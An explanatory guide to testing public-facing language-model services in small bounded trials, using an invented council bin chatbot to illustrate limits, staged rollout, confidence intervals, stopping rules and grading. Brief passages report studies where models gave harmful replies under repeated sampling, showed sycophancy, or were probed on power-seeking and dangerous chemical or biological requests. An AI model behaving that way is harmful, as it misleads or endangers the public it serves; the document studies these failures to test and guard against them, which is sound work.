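# Small Bounded Trials of Language Models Before Public Deployment

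## What a small bounded experiment is and why one is run

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue and answer other text. Businesses, hospitals and public bodies build services on these models, such as chatbots that answer customers' questions and agents that book appointments or issue refunds. A service is a public-facing system if its answers or actions reach members of the public directly. Before opening one to everybody, an organisation can run a bounded experiment, which is a small trial with limits set beforehand on who may take part, what they may ask about, how long the trial runs, what the system may do and how much damage a mistake can cause.

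A small bounded experiment is run mainly to find faults while they affect few people and staff can check every reply. If a town council's new chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong, forty volunteers who ask ten questions each will receive about eight wrong answers. Council staff can read all 400 replies and call the people who were misinformed. If the whole town uses the chatbot and asks 20,000 questions a month, about 400 wrong answers go out every month, and the council learns of them only if people complain.

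### The five limits

The council might set its limits as follows, and loosen them later if the first trial goes well.

| Limit | First trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 volunteers from the residents' panel | 1,000 residents whom the council invites by letter |
| Scope | Bins and recycling | Parking permits and council tax as well |
| Time | Three weeks, in office hours | Three months, at all hours |
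| Actions | Answers questions only | Can also book a bulky-waste collection, which the resident can cancel |
| Harm | No advice on asbestos or used needles; a van comes back if a wrong answer leads to a missed bin | An error could cost a resident a parking fine, which the council then cancels |

Scope, the set of questions a system is meant to handle, is the hardest of these limits to enforce, because people can type whatever they like. The chatbot has to recognise a question about housing benefit and pass it to the phone line, and the council has to test that behaviour too. The limit on actions matters because a wrong booking takes effect at once, whereas a resident can ignore a wrong sentence. Part of the limit on harm is the council's promise to put things right, which is separate from the software.

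Loosening one limit at a time is safer. If the council invites 1,000 people and adds parking permits in the same week, and errors then double, it will not know whether the new users or the new subject caused the rise. The Government Digital Service's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024) describes a similar approach in a real project, "starting small and scaling incrementally", with invited users and a chatbot that drew only on published pages.

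European law formally sets limits like these for "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for policing and border control. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test such a system in real conditions before selling it must submit a plan that fixes the place, the population and the period. The test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the work, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the company must immediately fix the problem or suspend the test. Recital 141 justifies these rules by the possible consequences for the individuals involved. A chatbot that answers questions about bins is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the same limits would be useful in testing one.

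### What can go wrong

A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, calls such statements "plausible-sounding". This makes them troublesome because a resident cannot tell from the wording that the chatbot has made up a collection date.

The council also cannot easily guess where the errors will fall. A system's capability boundary, the line between tasks it does reliably and tasks it does not, is irregular. People in the field call this jaggedness. The chatbot might explain the rules for a council tax discount correctly and then give the wrong bin day after a bank holiday. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models the same 200 radiology questions and found that dangerous mistakes clustered on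 certain questions. On each of the fifteen worst, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models picked an answer that could plausibly harm a patient. A tester who drew ten of the 200 questions at random would have had a 45% chance of drawing none of those fifteen.

How much harm a wrong answer does depends on whether anyone believes it. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Asking the question again is a poor defence. When Wind and colleagues repeatedly asked the models questions without giving them any reference material, the models repeated dangerous wrong answers almost as consistently as right ones (87.8 versus 94.9, where 100 means the same answer every time). These scores measure only consistency, and only a trial with people can show how persuasive the answers would be.

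### The parts of a public-facing system

The council's chatbot has at least five parts. The council usually rents the model from another company. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every question, such as to answer only from council pages and not to give legal advice. A retrieval step finds relevant pages of the council's website for the model to answer from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Filters are separate programs that block certain questions from reaching the model or certain answers from reaching residents. The interface is the page where residents type and read, with its warnings and links to sources.

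A change to any of these can change the answers, often in an unexpected direction. Commey added general-purpose rules that seemed like an improvement to the prompt of a small open model. The model's score on a test of answering and citing properly from documents fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

The effect of retrieval is just as hard to predict. In the radiology study, a simple search of a reference site raised the models' average accuracy from 73.5% to 76.0% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 9.6%. A multi-step search raised accuracy further, to 78.1%, but its high-risk error rate was 10.3%, higher than the simple search's. A team that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the version with more high-risk errors. When clinicians who knew the right answers wrote the background passage, accuracy reached 94.1%. No real service can count on having such passages, but the result suggests that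 accuracy depends heavily on the documents the models are given.

A model's results can also depend on how the questions reach it. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to the same OpenAI model through the public ChatGPT page and through the API, the connection that programmers use. On a set of safety questions without web search, the API scored 88.5% and the chat page 85.9%. With search on, the API scored 80.6% and the chat page 84.4%. Only about 4% of the web pages cited were common to both routes. The difference comes from everything OpenAI places between the user and the model, including the chat page's hidden instructions and moderation.

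In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the product around the models: a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction that capped the length of replies. The company's own tests and its staff's daily use did not reproduce the problem at first. Its remedies include releasing such changes gradually.

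Not every change makes a model less safe. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, software that organises a model's work into steps or shares it among several copies. Two of the scaffolds moved the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, and it had split up the questions in a way that dropped the answer options from most of what the models saw. The averages also hid differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, the third scaffold made one model worse by 16.8 points and another better by 18.8. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) also reports a scaffold that raised Claude to the top score on one measure but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o.

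A trial result applies only to the combination of parts tested. The council should record the version of each part and rerun at least its scripted tests when any of them changes. *Statement 35* of the Australian government's AI standard similarly calls for agencies to check code, model and data together, and to understand whether they can switch off a supplier's automatic model updates.

### Benchmarks, trials and launches

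A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and answers for comparing models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that general benchmarks track the progress of models over time and do not measure a model's fitness for any one task. The council could rent the highest-scoring model available and still give out last year's bin collection dates because the retrieval step had found an old page. The form of the questions also matters, since residents ask open questions rather than multiple-choice ones. Gringras found that turning multiple-choice items into open questions shifted safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, though the two forms needed different marking methods, which also contributed to the gap.

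Organisations that test real services seem to have reached the same view. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore-led exercise that paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants mostly relied on test questions specific to their own use, and rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check for offensive or unsafe content in applications with outside users. The foundation gives two reasons for testing more than the model itself. How much error people can tolerate depends on the setting, and every data source or process connected to the model is another place where the service can fail.

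Full deployment has the real users and consequences that a benchmark lacks, but the organisation no longer controls who asks what. Commey says that tests before launch catch the failures a team already knows about, while monitoring afterwards finds new ones. A bounded experiment lets an organisation find some of the new failures earlier, while it can still read every answer.

### The order of stages

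The older of the two main precedents for testing in stages comes from medicine. Researchers usually test a new drug first on a few dozen people, mainly to check its safety, and only later in large comparative trials. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, adapted those phases to medical AI. The analogy is imperfect because a drug's formula stays fixed, while, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes, suppliers release new models and organisations adjust their prompts. The other precedent is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest nine months later, because it feared that people would use the bigger ones for fake news and impersonation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the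 Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that the pauses left time to study the risks of each size before releasing the next. The stages limited the model's size, not the number of users, and OpenAI could not take back what it had published. Planned limits can also fail. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

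A public-facing system today usually goes through scripted tests, trials with volunteers, supervised live use, a limited pilot and then wider release, though the stages vary. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has three steps, from isolated testing through controlled human use to broad deployment. A five-stage scheme for hospitals in *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* includes a silent trial, in which the model runs on real cases but nobody uses its output, before the pilot.

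Scripted tests come first because they put no member of the public at risk. Council staff write questions they know the answers to and check the chatbot's replies, and a red team tries to make it misbehave. These tests show whether the chatbot can handle questions its builders thought of. Volunteers then do set tasks, such as finding out where to take an old fridge. The council learns whether people who did not build the chatbot can get correct answers from it and notice wrong ones.

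In supervised live use, residents ask about real problems, and a member of staff reads each draft answer before it goes out. This stage tests whether the system can handle the cases that actually arrive and whether the checker can catch its mistakes. A limited pilot removes the checker for a restricted group who bring their own questions. It shows what people ask on their own and what happens to them when an answer is wrong. Wider release tests whether the earlier results hold for residents who would not have volunteered.

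A good result at one stage of testing does not guarantee a good result at another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot with three levels. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes these as model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress the application, and field testing to see how people use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. In example results from NIST (2025), on a scale where 10 is the highest risk, a meal planner scored 6.30 with scripted prompts and 2.80 with ordinary users. The score of a chatbot meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot rose from 2.29 to 4.29. The field scores include users' own ratings, which scripted tests lack, but the meal planner's score still falls and the chatbot's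 still rises when only the annotators' labels are counted.

A stage gate is a condition, fixed beforehand, that the system must meet before the organisation widens the trial. The council might require the chatbot to refer every scripted question about asbestos to the phone line before any volunteer sees it. The condition should be fixed early because a team that has spent months on a product will be tempted to call almost any result good enough. How strict it is should depend on what the next stage puts at risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software for gallbladder surgery, proposes that evidence should grow stronger as the software's output comes closer to an irreversible act. A trial also needs a rule for stopping, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends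 setting in advance too. Choosing a numerical threshold for a gate is difficult because even forty right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of several per cent.

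## What the numbers from a small trial can prove

In a hypothetical trial of a council's waste chatbot, 75 residents ask four questions each, for a total of 300. Staff read every reply and find 270 correct, or 90%. None of the 30 wrong replies is dangerous. A dangerous reply is one that could injure someone who followed it, such as advice to break up an asbestos sheet. If the trial goes well, the council will share the chatbot with neighbouring towns, after which it expects 50,000 questions a month.

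Both results depend partly on luck, because another 75 residents would have asked different questions. The council can calculate how much the results might have varied by chance.

### How accurate the chatbot is

A confidence interval is a range of values for the true rate that is compatible with a sample's results. The usual "95%" means that if the council ran many such trials and calculated an interval after each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

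One good way to find the interval is Wilson's method, which tries out every possible true accuracy p. If the true accuracy is p, scores from trials of 300 questions scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/300), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations. The method keeps each p for which the council's actual score is that close:

|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/300)

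A true accuracy of 80% fails this test. The standard deviation would be 2.3 points, and a score of 90% would be more than four standard deviations away. A true accuracy of 87% passes, because 90% is only about one and a half standard deviations from it. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval, 86.1% and 92.9%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the general solution for a score p̂ on n questions, with z = 1.96:

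[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The council can say that the chatbot is right between 86% and 93% of the time. At 50,000 questions a month, that means between 3,500 and 7,000 wrong answers. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many test questions.

Many published evaluations use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. It gives nearly the same interval for the invented trial, 86.6% to 93.4%, but becomes unreliable with fewer questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula performs worst when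 every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If a chatbot gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's method gives 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. They accept that the simple formula works for large samples but decline to name a safe number of questions, since the better methods are just as easy to use. Their advice seems right, particularly because teams tend to break results into smaller groups. If 240 of the council's questions were about collection days, with 228 right answers (95%), and 60 were about other things, with 42 right (70%), the interval for those 60 would run from 57% to 80%, so the council would know rather little about the model's accuracy on them.

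Comparing two versions of the chatbot is even harder. If a new version scored 279 out of 300 on a separate set of questions, the difference of three percentage points would be compatible with a true change anywhere from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.5. The council would usually get a narrower range by giving both versions the same questions, because one version could not then get a harder set than the other.

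### How rare dangerous answers are

Zero dangerous answers in 300 does not mean a rate of zero. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p, it gets through 300 independent questions without one with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The council wants the largest p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 when a drug trial has found no harm. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used it in planning to calculate that 1,250 patients without a liver problem would put the true rate below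 2.4 per 1,000. The 3 changes with the confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends being flexible about that level for pilot data. At 99% the 3 becomes 4.6, and the council's limit rises to 1.5%.

A rate of 1% would mean 500 dangerous answers in 50,000 questions. That is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the trial results, and the true number of dangerous answers could be 5 or none. The number also depends on what counts as dangerous. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by the expected number of queries, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest includes gibberish. The council should write down its definition before anyone reads the replies.

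The same arithmetic gives the size of trial needed to catch a rare failure. A failure that happens once in a thousand questions appears at least once in n questions with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That probability reaches 95% at 2,995 questions.

| Questions, none with a dangerous answer | Highest rate compatible with this (95%) | Dangerous answers a month at that rate | Chance that a one-in-a-thousand failure would have appeared |
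|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 3,600 | 4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 95% |

If staff had found one dangerous answer in the 300, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%, using the exact binomial method that NIST suggests when there are very few failures.

### What weakens these figures

The calculations so far assume 300 independent questions, marked without error and drawn from the same mix the public will ask. The council's trial does not fully meet any of these assumptions.

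One resident's four questions tend to resemble each other. Somebody in a flat with shared bins may get four wrong answers for the same reason. The standard correction is the design effect, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* gives for patients who share a clinic:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per resident and ρ is the correlation between results from the same resident, which is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different residents and 1 if they are always the same. With four questions each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so the 300 questions are worth about 188 independent ones. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* uses this smaller number in place of n in Wilson's method, which widens the council's interval to between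 84.9% and 93.5%. If dangerous answers cluster to the same degree, the upper limit on their rate rises from 1% to 1.6%, or 800 a month. The council cannot check whether they do, because a trial without dangerous answers has no data for measuring their correlation. It would do better to recruit more residents, with fewer questions each. The same 300 questions split among thirty residents, ten each, would be worth only 107 independent ones.

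The correlation varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation within a template was 0.74, compared with about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. The textbook formula also underestimated the extra spread on the maths problems by 13 to 21%, until Qiu allowed for the limited supply of templates. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore a guess until the council has its own data, which can come from an earlier trial. On the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new one to within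 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

Asking the same question many times is an extreme case of clustering. Ten runs of the council's 300 questions would produce 3,000 answers but still cover only 300 questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Repeated runs can make estimates of accuracy on the fixed set very precise. They help less with estimates of general accuracy, because they average out a model's inconsistency on each question but cannot show how it would handle questions outside the set. Analysts who treat repeated runs as new questions can be badly overconfident. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites work in which the correct standard error was more than three times the usual one.

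Repeated runs still help find rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 requests that a model should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when each was tried once, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when each was tried 10,000 times. One harmless reply in a trial is therefore weak evidence that the model will always answer that request safely.

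The people who mark the answers make mistakes too, and so do the language models that many teams use as graders. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical screening. It needs the share of right answers that the grader marks as right (the sensitivity, q₁) and the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong (the specificity, q₀):

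true accuracy = (measured score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the council's grader fails 2% of right answers and passes 40% of wrong ones, a measured accuracy of 90% means a true accuracy of 86%. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. It overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher.

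To estimate the two rates, the council needs a sample of answers that both the grader and careful experts have marked. The uncertainty in that sample widens the final interval. With the example grader and a measured score of 30%, the council needs about 200 of these answers to get an interval ten points wide, even if the test has unlimited questions. When the trial is looking for dangerous answers, the errors that matter most are the dangerous answers staff miss. If staff recognise only 80% of dangerous answers, the upper limit on the rate of such answers after 300 clean replies is 1.25% instead of 1%.

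The mix of questions can distort the result more than any of this. A fifth of the trial's questions were about something other than collection days. If the public asks about other things half the time, accuracy falls to 82.5%, which is below the bottom of the council's interval. A bigger trial with the same mix would produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. Similarly, Qiu found that choosing software projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained, lowered average scores by 3 to 4 points. The rule of three has the same weakness, since 300 safe replies about bin days provide little evidence that replies about asbestos will be safe.

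### Stage gates as numerical rules

To define a stage gate numerically, the council has to set a measure, a threshold and the number of questions. It might decide to widen the trial if the lower end of the 95% interval for accuracy is at least 85% on 300 independent questions. That requires 268 right answers, so the invented chatbot just passes with 270. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 85% would pass about 2% of the time, but even a good one with a true accuracy of 90% would fail about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions the pass mark would be 873, and the 90% chatbot would almost always reach it.

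A gate should require evidence that the system is good enough, not just a lack of evidence that it is faulty. In an example from NIST, 26 out of 200 items are defective, which is 13%, and the buyer wants to know whether the true rate exceeds 10%. The lower 95% limit is 9.6% and the upper limit is about 17%, so the sample does not prove that the batch is bad or that it is good. If councils open chatbots unless a trial proves them faulty, they will open many faulty ones, especially if the trials are small.

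For dangerous answers, requiring none in 300 questions is a weak gate, because a chatbot that gives one in every thousand replies would pass 74% of the time. Requiring none in 3,000 is much stricter, but it would fail a chatbot 63% of the time even if its true rate were one in 3,000, a third of the 0.1% limit the gate is meant to enforce. Allowing one failure in about 4,700 questions enforces the same limit and fails good systems slightly less often, but it requires a longer trial. Statistics cannot settle which gate to choose, because that depends on how bad the danger is.

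### Why the council should not stop at a good moment

These rules work only if the council fixes the number of questions in advance. Scores vary most early in a trial. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 85% has a 40% chance of scoring at least 90% on its first 20 questions, but only about a 1% chance of doing so on 300. If the team checks the running score every day and stops when it likes the result, it will often stop when the score is high by chance.

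Medical statisticians have studied for decades how checking results before a trial ends can produce false alarms. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. Two-fifths of the way through, 45 patients had done well in one group and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but out of far more people, and it was no longer significant. In simulations of online experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them more than 8% of the time with two looks at the data and more than 11% with four. Dashboards make many more looks possible. When *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) compared six equally good simulated models and checked the ranking 200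 times, standard methods wrongly found differences between them in 30% to 51% of runs.

One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and demand stronger evidence at each. With five looks, a common rule lowers the usual 5% threshold to 1.6% at every look. Another is very strict at first and relaxes towards the end. A newer tool is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the team looks and whenever it stops. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build such sequences for tests in which each question is selected as the test proceeds, and report that selecting questions at random sometimes works better than more sophisticated methods. In the experiment with six tied models, a test of this kind cut the error rate to 1.6%.

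Some Bayesians think the worry is overdone. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the starting assumptions, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. That may be true when deciding what to believe about one chatbot. But a council setting a gate also needs to know how often its rule would let a bad chatbot through, and stopping when the results look good changes that rate. The paper itself proposes stopping when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the score, which is easier to accept. This requires the questions to come in random order and the model to stay the same throughout.

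Ciolino and colleagues point out that abandoning a hopeless trial early does not raise the rate of false positives. The council can likewise halt at the first dangerous answer without making a wrongful pass more likely. But a wrongful pass does become more likely if the council patches that one answer and begins a new count. A chatbot with a 1% rate of dangerous answers has a 5% chance of giving 300 answers without a dangerous one. If each patch fixes only the answer that staff saw and leaves the overall rate about the same, the chance of passing within five attempts is 22%.

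### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even 3,000 clean replies are consistent with as many as 50 dangerous answers a month, and few councils could read the 150,000 or so replies needed to bring that down to one. Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from each question. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the probability that a question draws the bad behaviour, instead of recording only whether a single reply shows it (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). They do this by asking the question many times, or by calculating from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words. Two questions that drew only clean replies in a trial may have very different probabilities, such as 0.5% and 0.001%.

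The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics for extreme events such as floods, the highest scores should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the number of questions expected after launch.

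In the council's case, suppose that one question in 30 has at least a 0.1% chance of a dangerous answer and one in 300 has at least a 1% chance. Each tenfold step in rarity then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. Extending the line gives a 4.6% chance for the worst question in 3,000 and 13% for the worst in 30,000. A trial that collected only one reply to each question would probably have missed all of these risks.

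Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Such forecasts can help tell a remote risk from a pressing one, but a factor of ten is a large error for a council, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%.

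The method assumes that questions after launch come from the same distribution as the test questions. The researchers had to check the forecasts against real answers, so they never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. That range covers the council's jump from 300 questions to 50,000, but not a jump from 1,000 to a billion.

Later results cast doubt on the assumption about the questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real users' prompts labeled "toxic", measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although it extended only from 250 prompts to 2,050. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the line fails if the tail is curved, or if public use includes a rare kind of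 prompt that the test lacked. Jones and colleagues may have had better results because they generated their misuse queries with a language model, using one instruction per substance, which probably made the queries more uniform than what real people type.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, training it so that its failures on common inputs predict its failures on rare ones. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the gain was much smaller, typically a factor of about 3 for the one model whose results they show in detail.

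Other work from 2026 tries to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe copy of a model, collect its bad answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the risk of a question by several orders of magnitude, so an exact figure for one wording may be a poor guide to the next. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an unsafe copy, and keep shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper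 Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking each into a chain of more likely steps.

The first two of these techniques need access to the model's internal workings, which a council that rents a model does not have. It could still ask each of its 300 questions 100 times and fit the line that Jones and colleagues describe. That would produce 30,000 replies, too many to read, so the council would need an automatic grader. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, a grader that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every real failure. For failures that rare, limits on what the chatbot may discuss and do protect the council more than any estimate of how often it fails.

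## Scripted tests before any member of the public takes part

Before inviting any volunteers, the council can ask the chatbot prepared questions to learn which subjects it handles well or poorly, as well as how often it is right overall.

### Building the question set

Staff start with a list of topics, preferably drawn from phone logs, emails and searches on the council's website, which show what residents want to know. Collection days will be the most common topic, but the list should also include rare subjects where a mistake could hurt someone, such as asbestos.

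For each topic, staff write questions, and whoever knows the subject best writes a reference answer that states what a correct reply must contain, what it may leave out and what would make it dangerous. The questions should vary in difficulty. Saying which bin takes pizza boxes requires one fact, but working out the collection day for a flat with shared bins after a bank holiday may require three facts from different pages. The people writing the answers often find that the council's own pages contradict each other, and no chatbot can answer reliably from such pages.

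Each question also needs several wordings, because residents do not write like council staff. Keith Porcaro, a law professor whose students audit legal chatbots, warns in Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) that people bring messy, emotional and incomplete stories. Alaska's courts varied the wording when they tested a chatbot on probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. Their test questions, listed in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), include both "How do I sell my mom's house?" and "How do I sell my dead mom's house?"

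Some test questions should be ambiguous or contain a mistake. If a resident asks whether the bin lorry is late, the chatbot needs to ask which street they live in. In September 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. One question gave the yearly allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot gave confident answers without correcting the figure.

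Other questions should fall outside the scope. The Alaskan list has "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me." The reference answer to the second has to include where to send the person for help, since a bare refusal would be a bad reply.

Finally, staff ask every question more than once. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scored 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Asking a question five times will catch only fairly common lapses. A chatbot that gets a question wrong 5% of the time will still answer it correctly five times in a row 77% of the time.

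### Grading the answers

An expert compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it on a written scale, which should separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. Porcaro's students graded a chatbot run by Nevada's courts on a five-grade scale, from "helpful and actionable" down to "harmful". Two experts should grade some of the same replies independently. If they often disagree, either the scale is unclear or the question has no settled answer.

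The council also has to decide how many errors it can accept. *Responsible by design*, a training session from the National Center for State Courts in the United States, bases the acceptable rate on the tool's use, its audience, the risk of harm and how often human staff make mistakes. To measure how often its own staff make mistakes, the council could ask its phone staff the same test questions and grade their answers too.

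Expert grading is slow. Suppose the council has four topics and, for each one, ten plain questions, ten in residents' own wording and ten with a complication. Asking all 120 questions five times produces 600 replies, which take 20 hours to grade at two minutes each. The council would have to repeat that work after every change to the system. Many teams therefore ask another language model to grade each reply, and give it the question, the reference answer and the scale.

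The council then has to measure how often this grader passes bad replies and how often it fails good ones, using a sample that experts have also marked. Overall agreement with the experts can be misleading. If 90 replies out of 100 are right, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches no errors. The sample should therefore contain plenty of bad replies, even if they are rare in practice.

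*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's grades for conversations about mental health with doctors' ratings. Twenty-seven doctors gave 488 ratings to 375 exchanges, which were spread evenly over the model's ten possible scores. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the model's was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Between two doctors it was 0.41, so the model matched the doctors slightly better than they matched each other, although that is a low standard. Because the calculation removed differences in how strict each doctor was, it shows that the model and the doctors ranked replies in a similar order, but they might still set the threshold between safe and unsafe in different places. The model agreed more closely (0.73) with a psychiatrist who scored 270 whole conversations, but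 he co-wrote the study.

The researchers also tried a second model as grader, and its scores correlated with the first one's at 0.91. Rewording the scale made little difference. These checks show that the results did not depend on one grader or one wording, though two models can miss the same problems. Models also gave milder scores to their own replies than other models did, so the council should not use the same model to write the answers and mark them.

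### Mapping and sorting the failures

Staff can use the grades to draw the map. The invented results below show how many replies out of 50 were correct. For asbestos and needles, a correct reply is one that refers the resident to the phone line.

| Topic | Plain question | Residents' own wording | Question with a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection days | 50 | 48 | 29 |
| What goes in which bin | 47 | 45 | 41 |
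| Bulky waste | 50 | 49 | 46 |
| Asbestos and needles | 50 | 36 | 31 |

The overall score is 87%, but it doesn't describe any of the topics well. The chatbot handles bulky waste almost perfectly but gets 42% of complicated questions about collection days wrong. When residents describe asbestos without naming it, for example as an old garage roof, the chatbot fails to refer them to the phone line 14 times in 50. Each cell is based on only ten different questions, so the numbers are more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for estimating error rates. The council might start its first trial with bulky waste alone.

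To fix the remaining failed replies, staff need to know why each one failed. They can find out only if the system records which pages the retrieval step returned.

| Cause | How staff recognise it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Document not found | The right page is not among those returned | Improve the search, or write the missing page |
| Misread | The right page is there, but the reply contradicts it | Make the page clearer, or change the model |
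| Invented | No page supports the claim | Tighten the instructions, or filter out unsupported claims |
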